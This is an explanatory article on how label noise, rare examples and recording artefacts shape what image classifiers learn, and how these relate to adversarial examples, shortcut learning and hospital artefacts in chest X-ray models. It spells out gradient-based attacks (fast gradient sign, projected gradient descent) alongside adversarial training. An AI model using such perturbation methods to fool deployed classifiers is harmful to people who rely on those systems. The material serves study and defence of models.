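# Outliers, noise and artefacts as learned patterns, and how they relate to adversarial examples

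## What outliers, noise, artefacts and adversarial examples are

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. The best-known cases are photographs. Changing the pixels in the right pattern, by amounts too small to notice, can make a network label a picture an ostrich when it had labelled the original correctly. Outliers, noise and artefacts are irregularities in a model's training data. They usually get there without anyone intending harm, and the model can learn them along with the regularities its designers wanted. Researchers have disagreed for more than a decade about whether such irregularities are part of the reason adversarial examples exist.

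### A classifier and its training data

A classifier is a function that takes an image, represented as a list of pixel values, and returns one label from a fixed set, such as "horse", "donkey" or "dog". A neural network does this using many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To set them, developers collect labelled photographs, called the training set, and choose a loss function, which is large when the network gives the recorded label a low probability and close to zero when it gives that label a high one. A common choice is minus the logarithm of the probability. For a photograph labelled "horse", the loss is then about 0.11 if the network gives "horse" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives a probability of 0.1. The training loss is the average loss over the training set. During training, developers make many small adjustments to the parameters, each in a direction that lowers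 the training loss.

Nothing in this procedure checks the labels. If someone filed a horse under "donkey", the loss falls when the network answers "donkey" for that photograph. Training that goes far enough ends in interpolation, where the network fits every training example exactly, including those with wrong labels. In the experiments in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), researchers replaced all the labels in an image dataset with random ones, left the training settings unchanged, and got networks that fitted the random labels perfectly. These networks did no better than guessing on new images, but the same kind of network does well on new images when it is trained on real labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats this as a puzzle for the classical theory, according to which a model flexible enough to fit random labels should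 generalise badly.

### Rare cases, random errors and recording traces

An outlier is a correctly recorded example that is unlike nearly all others of its class. If most of the horses in a training set stand side-on in a field, a photograph of a horse from below, in mid-jump, is an outlier. Its label is right, and a model can learn something useful about horses from it.

Noise is random variation, in the inputs or the labels, that carries no information about the true answer. Grain from a camera sensor is input noise, and a horse labelled "donkey" is label noise. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (Brodley and Friedl, 2011) traced wrong labels to subjective judgement, data-entry errors, and labellers who lacked the information to decide. Only the data-entry errors are likely to come close to uniform label noise, in which every label has the same chance of being flipped, because labellers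 tend to disagree about hard cases. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) found wrong labels even in the standard datasets MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes).

An artefact is a systematic trace of how people recorded, selected or processed the data. If the horse pictures came from one camera and the donkey pictures from another, the camera's signature predicts the label. Such signatures survive inside modern networks. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) studied 47 networks that turn images into lists of numbers for other programs to use. They trained a simple classifier on those numbers to guess how each image had been taken or processed. When testing for the camera's manufacturer, they masked 95% of each photograph so that its subject wouldn't give away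 the camera. There were nine manufacturers, so guessing at random would be right about 11% of the time. The classifier was right more than 20% of the time for every network trained to match images with captions, and more than 30% of the time for some.

D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Tale Of Two Long Tails* that collecting more rare cases can improve a model's performance on them, whereas more data does not make a corrupted label learnable, and the usual treatment is to remove it or give it less weight. Artefacts are worse in one respect, because using them raises accuracy on any test data that came through the same process. Brodley and Friedl warned that if one mechanism labelled both the training and the test data, a high test score may only mean that the classifier has fitted the mechanism's systematic errors.

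### Why inputs and labels are not enough

A person can look at the jumping horse and the misfiled horse and tell which one is mislabelled. Training uses only pixel values and labels, and when an example is the only one of its kind, the rest of the data provides no evidence for or against its label.

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) makes the point precise by treating each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as horses in fields and horses in mid-jump. In a training set of *n* examples, a subpopulation that makes up roughly 1/*n* of the data will often appear once, and learning that example helps the model label later examples of the same kind. A far rarer subpopulation may also appear once, but learning it gains almost nothing. Nobody can tell from the single example which case it is, or whether its label is wrong. A wrong label among many similar pictures is easier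 to detect because the labels on the others contradict it. Feldman's memorisation score measures how much likelier a model is to give an example its training label if that example was in the training set. The score is high for a fitted lone example whether or not learning it is useful.

D'souza and colleagues saw this overlap in practice. They built training sets in which 20% of the images were atypical, 20% had shuffled labels and 60% were typical, then ranked the images by the probability that the network gave to the recorded label. By the end of ordinary training, the atypical and mislabelled images occupied the same low ranks. When the researchers added flipped and cropped copies of the images, the atypical ones rose in the ranking while the mislabelled ones mostly stayed at the bottom. But adding the copies relies on someone's judgement that, for example, a mirrored image of a horse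 still shows a horse, and that knowledge was not in the original inputs and labels.

For artefacts there is a small worked example in Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*. Imagine coloured digits with two possible labels and two cues, shape and colour. Shape agrees with the label in 75% of images and colour in 85%. Here are two ways the data could have arisen:

- Shape determines the label, with 25% random error. Colour merely follows the label, 80% of the time at one collection site and 90% at another.
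- Colour determines the label, with 15% random error. Shape merely follows the label, 80% of the time at one site and 70% at the other.

When the two sites are pooled equally, the frequencies are identical in both worlds. Both cues match the label in 63.75% of images, colour alone in 21.25%, shape alone in 11.25% and neither in 3.75%. No amount of such data is enough to identify which cue is the artefact, and Lin and colleagues prove a general version of this claim. A learning method will still favour one cue, because every model and training method has an inductive bias, a tendency to favour some of the functions that fit the data over others. The favoured cue is the real cause in only one of the two worlds. One method designed to find the stable cue scored 67.2% on test data where shape was the real cause and 17.8% where colour was. A record of which site each image came from removes the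 ambiguity, and a method with access to that record scored 66.4% and 84.7% respectively.

### Measuring errors

Test error is the probability that a classifier *f* mislabels a fresh example (*x*, *y*) from the same distribution *D* as the training data. Error under random noise is the probability that *f* mislabels the example after a random disturbance is added to *x*. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), an image classifier mislabelled about 1.7% of inputs after Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05 was added to them.

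Adversarial error replaces the random draw by a search for the worst case. Sanyal and colleagues define it as

$$R_{\mathrm{adv},\gamma}(f;D)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,\exists\, z\in B_\gamma(x):\ f(z)\neq y\,\big].$$

Here *B*<sub>γ</sub>(*x*) is the ball of all inputs within distance γ of *x*, and γ is the perturbation budget. What the budget limits depends on the norm used to measure distance. The maximum norm limits the change to any single pixel, while the Euclidean norm limits the square root of the summed squared changes. Adversarial error is the share of inputs for which at least one change within the budget causes a wrong output.

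Since *x* lies in its own ball, adversarial error is never lower than test error, and it never decreases as γ grows. It can also be very high while error under noise is very low. If one perturbation in a million within the budget changes the output from horse to donkey, the photograph counts as a full adversarial error but adds almost nothing to error under noise. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) analyses a semi-random setting between the two, in which the worst case is confined to a randomly chosen subspace. Some authors measure distance instead of error. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) takes the smallest change that flips the output and averages it over inputs, so a larger number means a more robust classifier.

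### How a gradient finds a perturbation

Training uses a gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter increases. An attacker can compute a gradient for the input instead, holding the parameters fixed and calculating how fast the loss would rise if each pixel of the horse photograph got brighter. The attacker then brightens the pixels with a positive rate and darkens those with a negative one.

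The fast gradient sign method does this in one step. It replaces *x* by

$$x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big),$$

where *L* is the loss, θ the parameters and ε the budget. Only the sign of each rate matters, because under the maximum norm every pixel may use its whole allowance whatever the others do.

A single gradient step is a crude attack if the loss is curved. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. If a step leaves the permitted ball, the method moves the input back to the nearest permitted point (the projection). In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much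 better. An adversarial example may still exist when an attack fails, so error rates from attacks are lower bounds on adversarial error.

Mądry and colleagues also gave the standard form of the defence, adversarial training:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big],$$

with *S* the set of permitted perturbations. The inner part is the attack and the outer part is ordinary training. At each step the developer attacks the current network, keeps the original labels on the perturbed images, and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on them. The attack has to start afresh each time, since the network has changed. In 2017 the best networks of Mądry and colleagues kept an accuracy above 89% on MNIST and of 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks the team tried.

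### The papers of 2013 and 2014

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image, in the Euclidean norm, that would make a network give a chosen wrong label while keeping all pixel values within the allowed range. The search succeeded for every sample on every network they studied. On MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1, changes averaging about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of standard deviation 1 made the digits hardly readable, but about half of the answers were still correct.

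Szegedy and colleagues tested whether overfitting explains adversarial examples. A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training sample that do not hold elsewhere. If this were the only cause, an image made to fool one network should not fool another trained on a different sample. They split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000, trained networks on each, and tested adversarial examples made for one half's network on the other's. With perturbations at their original size, these examples caused errors 5.9% of the time, against 2.4% for random noise of similar size. With perturbations enlarged to a standard deviation of 0.1, they caused errors 43% of the time, against 2.7% for noise. They conclude that adversarial examples are "not just the results of overfitting". Much of the effect disappeared when the training data changed, so part of it may depend on the sample.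 They only guess at the cause, suggesting that adversarial inputs are extremely improbable yet lie close to almost every ordinary input, as rational numbers lie among the reals.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that overfitting "cannot readily account" for how often different models give the same wrong label to the same adversarial example, because models that overfit in different ways should make different mistakes. The paper instead attributes adversarial examples to networks behaving too much like linear functions.

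Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of plus or minus 0.01, and a positive score means "horse". Moving one input up or down by 0.02 shifts the score by 0.0002. If every input is moved and a coin toss picks each direction, the shifts mostly cancel. The sum of *n* independent steps has a standard deviation of √*n* times the step size, which here is 100 × 0.0002 = 0.02. If someone who knows the weights picks the directions, all the shifts can lower the score, by a total of 10,000 × 0.0002 = 2. A horse with a score of 1 is fifty standard deviations away from an error under the coin toss, but the chosen directions lower its score to −1. Both perturbations change each pixel by the same amount, but the ratio between their effects is √*n*, so it grows with the number of inputs.

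This also explains the results of a control experiment in the same paper. A network without special training misclassified 89.4% of fast-gradient-sign examples on MNIST. Adversarial training cut the error rate to 17.9%, while training on randomly perturbed images left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. Random perturbations almost never point in the damaging direction, so a network learns little from them.

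It is less clear whether real networks are linear enough for the linear explanation to hold. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the path from an image to its adversarial version, found more bends in the network's response along it than along random directions, and concluded that this falsifies that explanation. The result does count against a strict version, but the arithmetic only requires many small effects to add up, which can also happen in a function with many bends.

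### What is in dispute

The 10,000-input example starts with given weights and contains no wrong label, rare case or camera signature. But a real classifier learns its weights from training data, so irregularities in that data may have shaped the directions that an attacker uses.

One position is that these irregularities cause the sensitivity, at least under some conditions. Sanyal and colleagues prove that for certain data distributions, any classifier that interpolates enough randomly flipped labels must have high adversarial error. They make a weaker claim about ordinary practice, where they say classifiers are far more vulnerable than memorised noise can explain, so label noise is only part of the cause. Those who follow Goodfellow and colleagues see the irregularities as closer to incidental, because a high-dimensional score learned from flawless data would have the same weakness. Others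 look to non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label on ordinary data but that a small perturbation can reverse. On this view, it matters whether a pattern exists in the world or comes from how someone recorded the data.

Superposition is a newer candidate explanation for adversarial examples. A network in superposition represents more features than a layer has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap and changing the activations along one direction also affects other features. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the primary cause, while noting that the field has no consensus on the mechanism. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) makes the weaker claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and that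 it complements the older explanations. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open question.

In principle, researchers could test these positions by removing the irregularities from the training data, retraining the model, and measuring adversarial error again at the same budget. If the error drops to about the level of the test error, the irregularities were the cause; if it drops part of the way, they contributed; and if it doesn't change, they were incidental. This is straightforward for labels that researchers have flipped themselves, but not for artefacts, because someone first has to decide which of the predictive patterns in the data are artefacts, and that can't be determined from the data alone.

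## How a network memorises noise and rare cases

A trained network may output the recorded label for every photograph in its training set, including the horse mislabelled "donkey". It usually fits the side-on horses early in training, and the mislabelled horse and the jumping horse much later.

### Why common patterns come first

Suppose the training set has 100 similar photographs of side-on horses, of which 99 are labelled "horse" and one is mislabelled "donkey". One parameter raises the score for "horse" on all 100, while another responds only to an odd patch of grass in the mislabelled photograph. With the logarithmic loss, each photograph pushes on the score with a strength of 1 minus the probability that the network gives to its recorded label. At the start both labels have a probability of 0.5, so every photograph pushes with a strength of 0.5. On the shared parameter, the correctly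 labelled photographs push one way with a total of 49.5 and the mislabelled one pushes the other way with 0.5. The net push of 49 is 98 times the push of 0.5 that the mislabelled photograph exerts on the grass parameter. After a few steps the network predicts "horse" for all 100.

Once the network gives "horse" a probability of 0.99, each of the 99 correctly labelled photographs pushes on the shared parameter with a strength of only 0.01, or 0.99 in total. The misfiled photograph pushes the other way with a strength of 0.99, because its recorded label now has a probability of 0.01, so the shared parameter stops moving. The misfiled photograph's push on the grass parameter is almost twice as strong as at the start, and nothing opposes it. Further training changes that parameter until the network classifies this photograph as "donkey" and still classifies the other 99 as "horse".

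*Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, gives much the same explanation for the order of learning in real networks, though these don't have a parameter set aside for a patch of grass. Early in training, the gradients from examples that share a pattern add up, while those from noisy and atypical examples conflict and partly cancel. The network also learns the jumping horse late, even though its label is right, because few other photographs produce gradients in the same direction.

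### Room for exceptions

The late stage needs spare parameters. Zhang and colleagues prove in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can fit any labels on *n* examples of *d* inputs each. Their network first reduces each example to a weighted sum of its inputs, with the weights chosen so that no two examples get the same sum. It then has one unit for each example, which outputs zero until the sum reaches a threshold just below that example's own, and rises in a straight line after that.

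Suppose three images sit at positions 1, 2 and 3, and the middle one is the misfiled horse. The outputs should be +1, −1 and +1. The units start at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. A slope of 2 for the first unit gives the right output at position 1. At position 2 that unit alone would give 3, so the second unit gets a slope of −8, which subtracts 4 and leaves −1. At position 3 the first two units together give −7, and a slope of 16 for the third unit adds the missing 8. Each unit corrects the output for its own image without changing the outputs for earlier ones. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, about 102,000 weights would be enough, and one of the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on that dataset had 1.65 million.

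The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, but the random-label experiments show that ordinary training can find such weights. On CIFAR-10 with random labels, the 1.65-million-parameter network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 9.78% on new ones, where guessing gives 10%. With the true labels and the same settings, it reached 100% and 85.75%. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. Training on random labels took longer, but only by a small constant factor.

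Zhang and colleagues also tried mixtures of true and random labels. The networks fitted the whole training set however many labels were random, but their error on new images rose steadily towards the 90% of random guessing as the share of random labels grew. When the researchers replaced the images themselves with random pixels, the networks began to fit sooner than they did with real images and random labels. The researchers suggest that random images are easier to fit with arbitrary labels because they lie further apart than photographs of the same kind of object.

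The random-label result is evidence against the idea that training only reaches simple functions, which would make these networks simpler than their size suggests. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* explains, a training method with that limit would have failed to fit the random labels.

### Experiments on the order of learning

A network's ability to memorise a whole dataset doesn't show that it learns real data this way. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network on real data and on random inputs. They trained it for a single pass through the data from each of 100 random starting points, and counted how often it got each of 1,000 examples wrong. With real data, it got many examples right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time. With random inputs, the examples differed only about as much as they would by chance.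 Some real examples are easy because they fit a pattern that the network learns in the first pass, and random inputs have no such pattern.

Arpit and colleagues then replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random ones and tracked accuracy on held-out images during training. Accuracy peaked before the network had fitted most of the training set, then fell as the network fitted the wrong labels. In the same period, a growing share of the held-out images had a point very close by that the network labelled differently. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) describes a consistent result from 2020. Networks trained on partly wrong labels went through an early phase in which they often gave the mislabelled training images their true labels.

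Something similar happens in a model simple enough to solve with statistical physics. In the doctoral thesis *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2024/2025), Thériault has one small network generate data and a second one learn from them. If the first network's weights are correlated, the second goes through several regimes as data are added, learning those weights in more detail in each. Arpit and colleagues instead kept the data fixed and trained for longer, so the parallel is loose.

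Size and training method also affect how much a network memorises. On MNIST, Arpit and colleagues needed larger networks to get the best held-out accuracy when the data contained noise. They suggest that the extra units let a network fit the noise without disturbing what it learns from the rest of the data. They saw no such relationship for random labels on CIFAR-10. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made networks slower to fit random labels but hardly affected accuracy on real data. Feldman disagrees that this shows networks can learn without memorising. With the true labels, almost all of these networks still fitted the training data nearly perfectly but got at most 78% of test images right, so they must have memorised many of the true labels.

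### The memorisation score

Feldman's score makes it possible to say which labels a network has memorised. For a training method *A*, a training set *S* and its *i*-th example (*x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *y*<sub>*i*</sub>), it is

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i],$$

where *S*<sup>∖*i*</sup> is the training set without that example, and *h* is the trained model, which varies with the random choices made in training. Suppose 95% of the networks trained with the jumping horse label it correctly, and 20% of those trained without it do. The score is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. For a side-on horse the two figures might be 99% and 98%, which gives 0.01, since the other horses already determine the answer. The misfiled horse could easily score 0.9.

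Applying the definition directly to 50,000 examples, with a standard error of 0.1, would take millions of training runs, because each example needs its own set of networks trained without it. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data. With 2,000 such networks, each image is in the training data of about 1,400 and missing from about 600, so the same networks provide a comparison for every image.

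They also looked for where in the network memorisation happens. They trained a network on all of CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer on random subsets. Only 38 training images then had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The earlier layers had already placed memorised images near other images with the same recorded label.

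### Why memorising rare cases can lower test error

Feldman starts from the fact that nobody can tell from a single example how common its kind is. To quantify the effect of this uncertainty, he considers 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. In a training set of *n* = 50,000 examples, about 17% are then the only ones from their subpopulation. The rarest subpopulation has a frequency of about 0.09/*n*, but one that appears exactly once in the training set has an expected frequency of about 0.47/*n*.

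This expected frequency, which Feldman writes as τ<sub>1</sub>, is the price of ignoring a lone example. His theorem implies that

$$\text{expected test error}\ \geq\ \text{lowest achievable error}+\tau_1\times\text{expected number of lone examples not fitted}.$$

A model that fits none of the lone examples loses about 0.17 × 0.47, or 8 percentage points of accuracy. If there are ten equally common classes, guessing recovers a tenth of this, so the model's error is about 7 points above the lowest achievable error of about 15%. The argument depends on the long tail, because the loss is negligible if hardly any of the data belong to subpopulations with a frequency near 1/*n*.

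Feldman's argument does not justify memorising every wrong label. If a lone example's recorded label is more likely to be right than any other label, fitting it is the better choice, although the expected gain shrinks as the difference in likelihood shrinks. But 99 similar photographs show what the misfiled side-on horse's label should have been, and Feldman says that memorising such an example is unnecessary and can do harm. He argues that networks fit such examples anyway because the usual benchmarks contain few wrong labels, mostly on atypical examples, and developers have tuned their methods to memorise aggressively.

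Fitting one jumping horse helps only if the model then does better on other jumping horses, and the argument also assumes that it does. Feldman shows that this holds for some linear classifiers and thinks it likely for deep networks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, considers it unclear how well theoretical settings of this kind carry over to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare cases can help a model with new combinations of rare features, so the benefits can reach beyond an example's own subpopulation.

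### Removing the memorised examples

If the theory is right, removing memorised examples from the training set should lower test accuracy. In Feldman and Zhang's ImageNet experiments, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. So most of the loss might have come from having less data. But the memorised set included mislabelled and ambiguous images, and if memorised images were useless, removing them would have lowered accuracy less than removing random ones.

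To test the theory more closely, Feldman and Zhang ran a second experiment. They searched CIFAR-100 for pairs of a memorised training image and a test image of the same class, where training on the first raised accuracy on the second by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 such pairs, covering 888 test images, of which 774 depended on a single training image. They then removed the training images in these pairs, which were at most 2% of the training set. Accuracy on the affected test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, and overall accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. The affected images account for nearly all of the overall fall, as expected if each memorised example helps only with examples like it.

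Some of these pairs are weak evidence about rare kinds of object, because they result from how people collected CIFAR-100, which contains many near-duplicates. Where a training image raised accuracy by more than 40 points, the two pictures were almost always near-copies or came from the same series of photographs. But more than 80% of the pairs had weaker effects, and most of those showed similar-looking objects from different sets of photographs.

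### Benign overfitting and double descent

Memorising wrong labels often does little harm on ordinary test data. This is called benign overfitting. In the example with the 100 horses, the correction for the misfiled photograph ended up on a parameter that responds to one patch of grass. New photographs of horses rarely contain that patch, so the network still labels them correctly. Benign overfitting requires enough spare parameters to hold the corrections with little effect on ordinary inputs, and a training method that puts the corrections on those parameters.

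Zhang and colleagues fitted every MNIST training label exactly without a deep network, by solving a system of equations, and got a test error of 1.2%. Adding regularisation, a penalty that discourages complicated fits, did not reduce the error. On CIFAR-10, regularisation reduced the error of a similar method from 17% to 15%, so fitting everything exactly isn't always best. In *Fit without fear*, a review of the mathematics of interpolation (fitting the training data exactly), Belkin (2021) says that good generalisation does not require interpolation. Feldman adds that for the problems in which theorists have proved interpolation harmless, methods that don't interpolate do at least as well. These proofs therefore don't explain why one would want to interpolate, which the long-tail argument tries to do.

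Overfitting does the most harm when a model is only just large enough to fit its training data. Such a model has no spare parameters, so its corrections for wrong labels have to use parameters that also affect ordinary inputs. A larger model can fit the data in many ways. In linear models, gradient descent that starts from zero converges to the exact fit whose weights have the smallest norm, which tends to spread the corrections thinly. A small norm can't be the whole explanation, because when Zhang and colleagues preprocessed the MNIST images, the norm of their exact fit rose from about 220 to 390 while the test error halved.

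As a model grows, its test error can follow a curve called double descent. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) summarises this finding from 2019. Test error first falls, then rises as the model approaches the interpolation threshold, the size at which it fits the training data perfectly, and can fall again beyond that size. Classical theory predicted only the first fall and the rise. Longer training can produce the same curve in a model of fixed size. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) explains both cases in terms of effective model complexity, which is roughly the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost without error. Increasing this number should lower test error if it is well below or well above the size of the training set, but could raise or lower the error if it is near that size.

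Wrong labels raise the test-error peak in double descent. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) reports experiments with 0%, 10% and 20% label noise. Small networks trained on 4,000 MNIST digits showed double descent at 10% and 20%. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 showed it at all three levels, and with more noise the peak was higher and came at a larger model size, since it takes more parameters to fit more exceptions. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reports that the loss changed most abruptly around training images at the interpolation threshold, and that the changes were sharper around mislabelled images than around correctly labelled ones.

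Recent work has made double descent look less general and less specific to neural networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it to three decades before its rediscovery in 2019 and reproduces it in a linear model. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that it is not expected when developers use common remedies such as stopping training early, and that it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models and image transformers improve with size. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) re-examined an MNIST case in which the second descent began exactly where the method of setting the initial weights changed. The larger models were simpler by the paper's own measure, and the double descent disappeared when that measure replaced the number of parameters, though it did not disappear for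 random forests, another kind of classifier. The number of parameters is thus a poor guide to a model's capacity to memorise exceptions.

### Outliers that push in opposite directions

The rare examples discussed so far are learned late because they have little effect on the parameters. In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) found small groups of images that dominate stretches of training. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and recorded its loss on every training image. At each step, they picked the images whose loss had risen or fallen the most and sorted them by eye. The images tended to form pairs of groups that share a strong visual cue but have different labels, such as planes and other things against a blue sky, or cars and trucks with wheels and headlights.

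A change that makes the network more likely to predict "plane" for blue backgrounds lowers the loss on the first group and raises it on the second by a similar amount. Early in training, the network settles where these two effects balance. Near that point the loss is roughly a parabola, and each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the lowest point by 1 − η*k*, where η is the step size and *k* the curvature. If η*k* is 0.5, the distance halves. If it is 2.1, the step overshoots and lands 1.1 times as far away on the other side, and the next step overshoots again.

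According to Rosenfeld and Risteski, the curvature rises during training because the network amplifies the features it uses, including its response to sky. The loss then alternates between being high on one group and high on the other, and the swings grow. The average loss barely changes at first because most images contain no sky. Eventually it spikes, and the network either reduces its use of the cue or jumps to a different region of parameter values. Random noise has a weaker effect because it is more diffuse, and training reduces its influence.

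The researchers tested this account by showing the network a plain block of sky colour during training, and its class probabilities swung as predicted. The pattern also appeared in other image networks and in transformers trained on text. But the researchers offer no formal definition of an outlier. A small network fitted to evenly spaced points on a smooth curve also behaved this way, although those data contain no outliers in the usual sense. The effect seems to depend on how strongly an example activates the network's internal features, and rarity only partly determines that.

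Because of such groups, a network does not always learn common patterns first. A new network responds to a blue background long before it has the features to tell a plane from a bird. Using the background to predict "plane" is then the quickest way to lower the loss, even though a blue background does not make something a plane.

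## How recording artefacts become general rules

A wrong label on one photograph has little effect beyond that photograph, because the network needs a separate correction to fit it. A mark shared by many photographs has a much wider effect. Suppose a training set contains 100 photographs of horses and 100 of donkeys, and an agency's tag appears in the corner of 20 horse photographs and no donkey photographs. Training on each of those 20 strengthens the link between the tag and "horse", and no donkey photograph weakens it, so the network learns the tag early, as it does the shape of a horse. The tag then counts towards "horse" in any new photograph that contains it.

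Feldman's memorisation score does not detect when a network learns an artefact shared by several examples. If 20 photographs contain the same tag and developers leave one out of training, the network still learns the tag from the other 19, so each photograph has a score near zero. Searching for wrong labels does not find these photographs either, because all their labels are right.

A rule like this is a shortcut. It works on the training distribution by relying on an artefact or other incidental cue, and fails when the cue changes. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats "shortcut" as equivalent to "Clever Hans" behaviour, named after a horse that seemed to understand human language but relied on his questioners' facial expressions.

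### Why test data from the same source miss the shortcut

Developers usually shuffle their data and set part of it aside for testing. If a fifth of the horse images contain a tag, about a fifth of the horse images in the test set will too, and a network that relies on the tag will classify those images correctly.

Medical studies often measure performance by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased scan gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

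Imagine two hospitals that supply 1,000 scans each. At hospital A 30% of the patients have the disease, and at hospital B 2% do. Each hospital's scanner leaves its own mark, and a model gives every scan from A a high score and every scan from B a low one, ignoring the patient's body altogether. The pooled data contain 320 diseased scans (300 from A and 20 from B) and 1,680 healthy ones (700 from A and 980 from B). The model ranks a pair correctly when the diseased scan is from A and the healthy one from B, and it ties when both are from the same hospital. So

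$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{300\times 980+\tfrac12\,(300\times 700+20\times 980)}{320\times 1680}\approx 0.76.$$

Within either hospital all the scores are tied, so the AUC is 0.5. More test scans from the same two hospitals would only confirm the figure of 0.76. To expose the shortcut, someone has to use scans from a hospital where the mark has no predictive value, or test each hospital separately, which requires a record of where each scan came from.

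### Pneumonia and the hospital of origin

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH. This gap probably arose partly because most of the Mount Sinai X-rays were portable scans of inpatients, and partly because the software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted possible pneumonia more liberally. Ranking the pooled test images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia.

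A neural network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test images, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images and 0.733 on the NIH's. Networks trained and tested on a single hospital scored 0.802 for Mount Sinai and 0.750 for the NIH, so the combined training hardly improved the network's ability to tell sick from healthy patients within a hospital. On the Indiana images, the combined network scored 0.815, better than the single-hospital networks (0.756 and 0.725), but all three figures are rough because the Indiana data had only 39 pneumonia cases.

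To check that the difference in disease rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on the two hospitals | AUC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
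| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital was a stronger predictor of the disease, the networks did better on the hospitals they were trained on and worse in Indiana. This is stronger evidence than the original comparison, because the five sets were designed to differ in only one way, while the three hospitals differ in many.

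A network trained to identify the hospital an image came from was right for 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. One obvious cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have been enough to hide the hospital, because other parts of the image also identified it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of them on average were each sufficient to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

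The problem can also occur when a network is trained and tested at a single hospital. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays without one error in 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% for inpatients and 32.8% in the emergency department.

### COVID-19 radiographs

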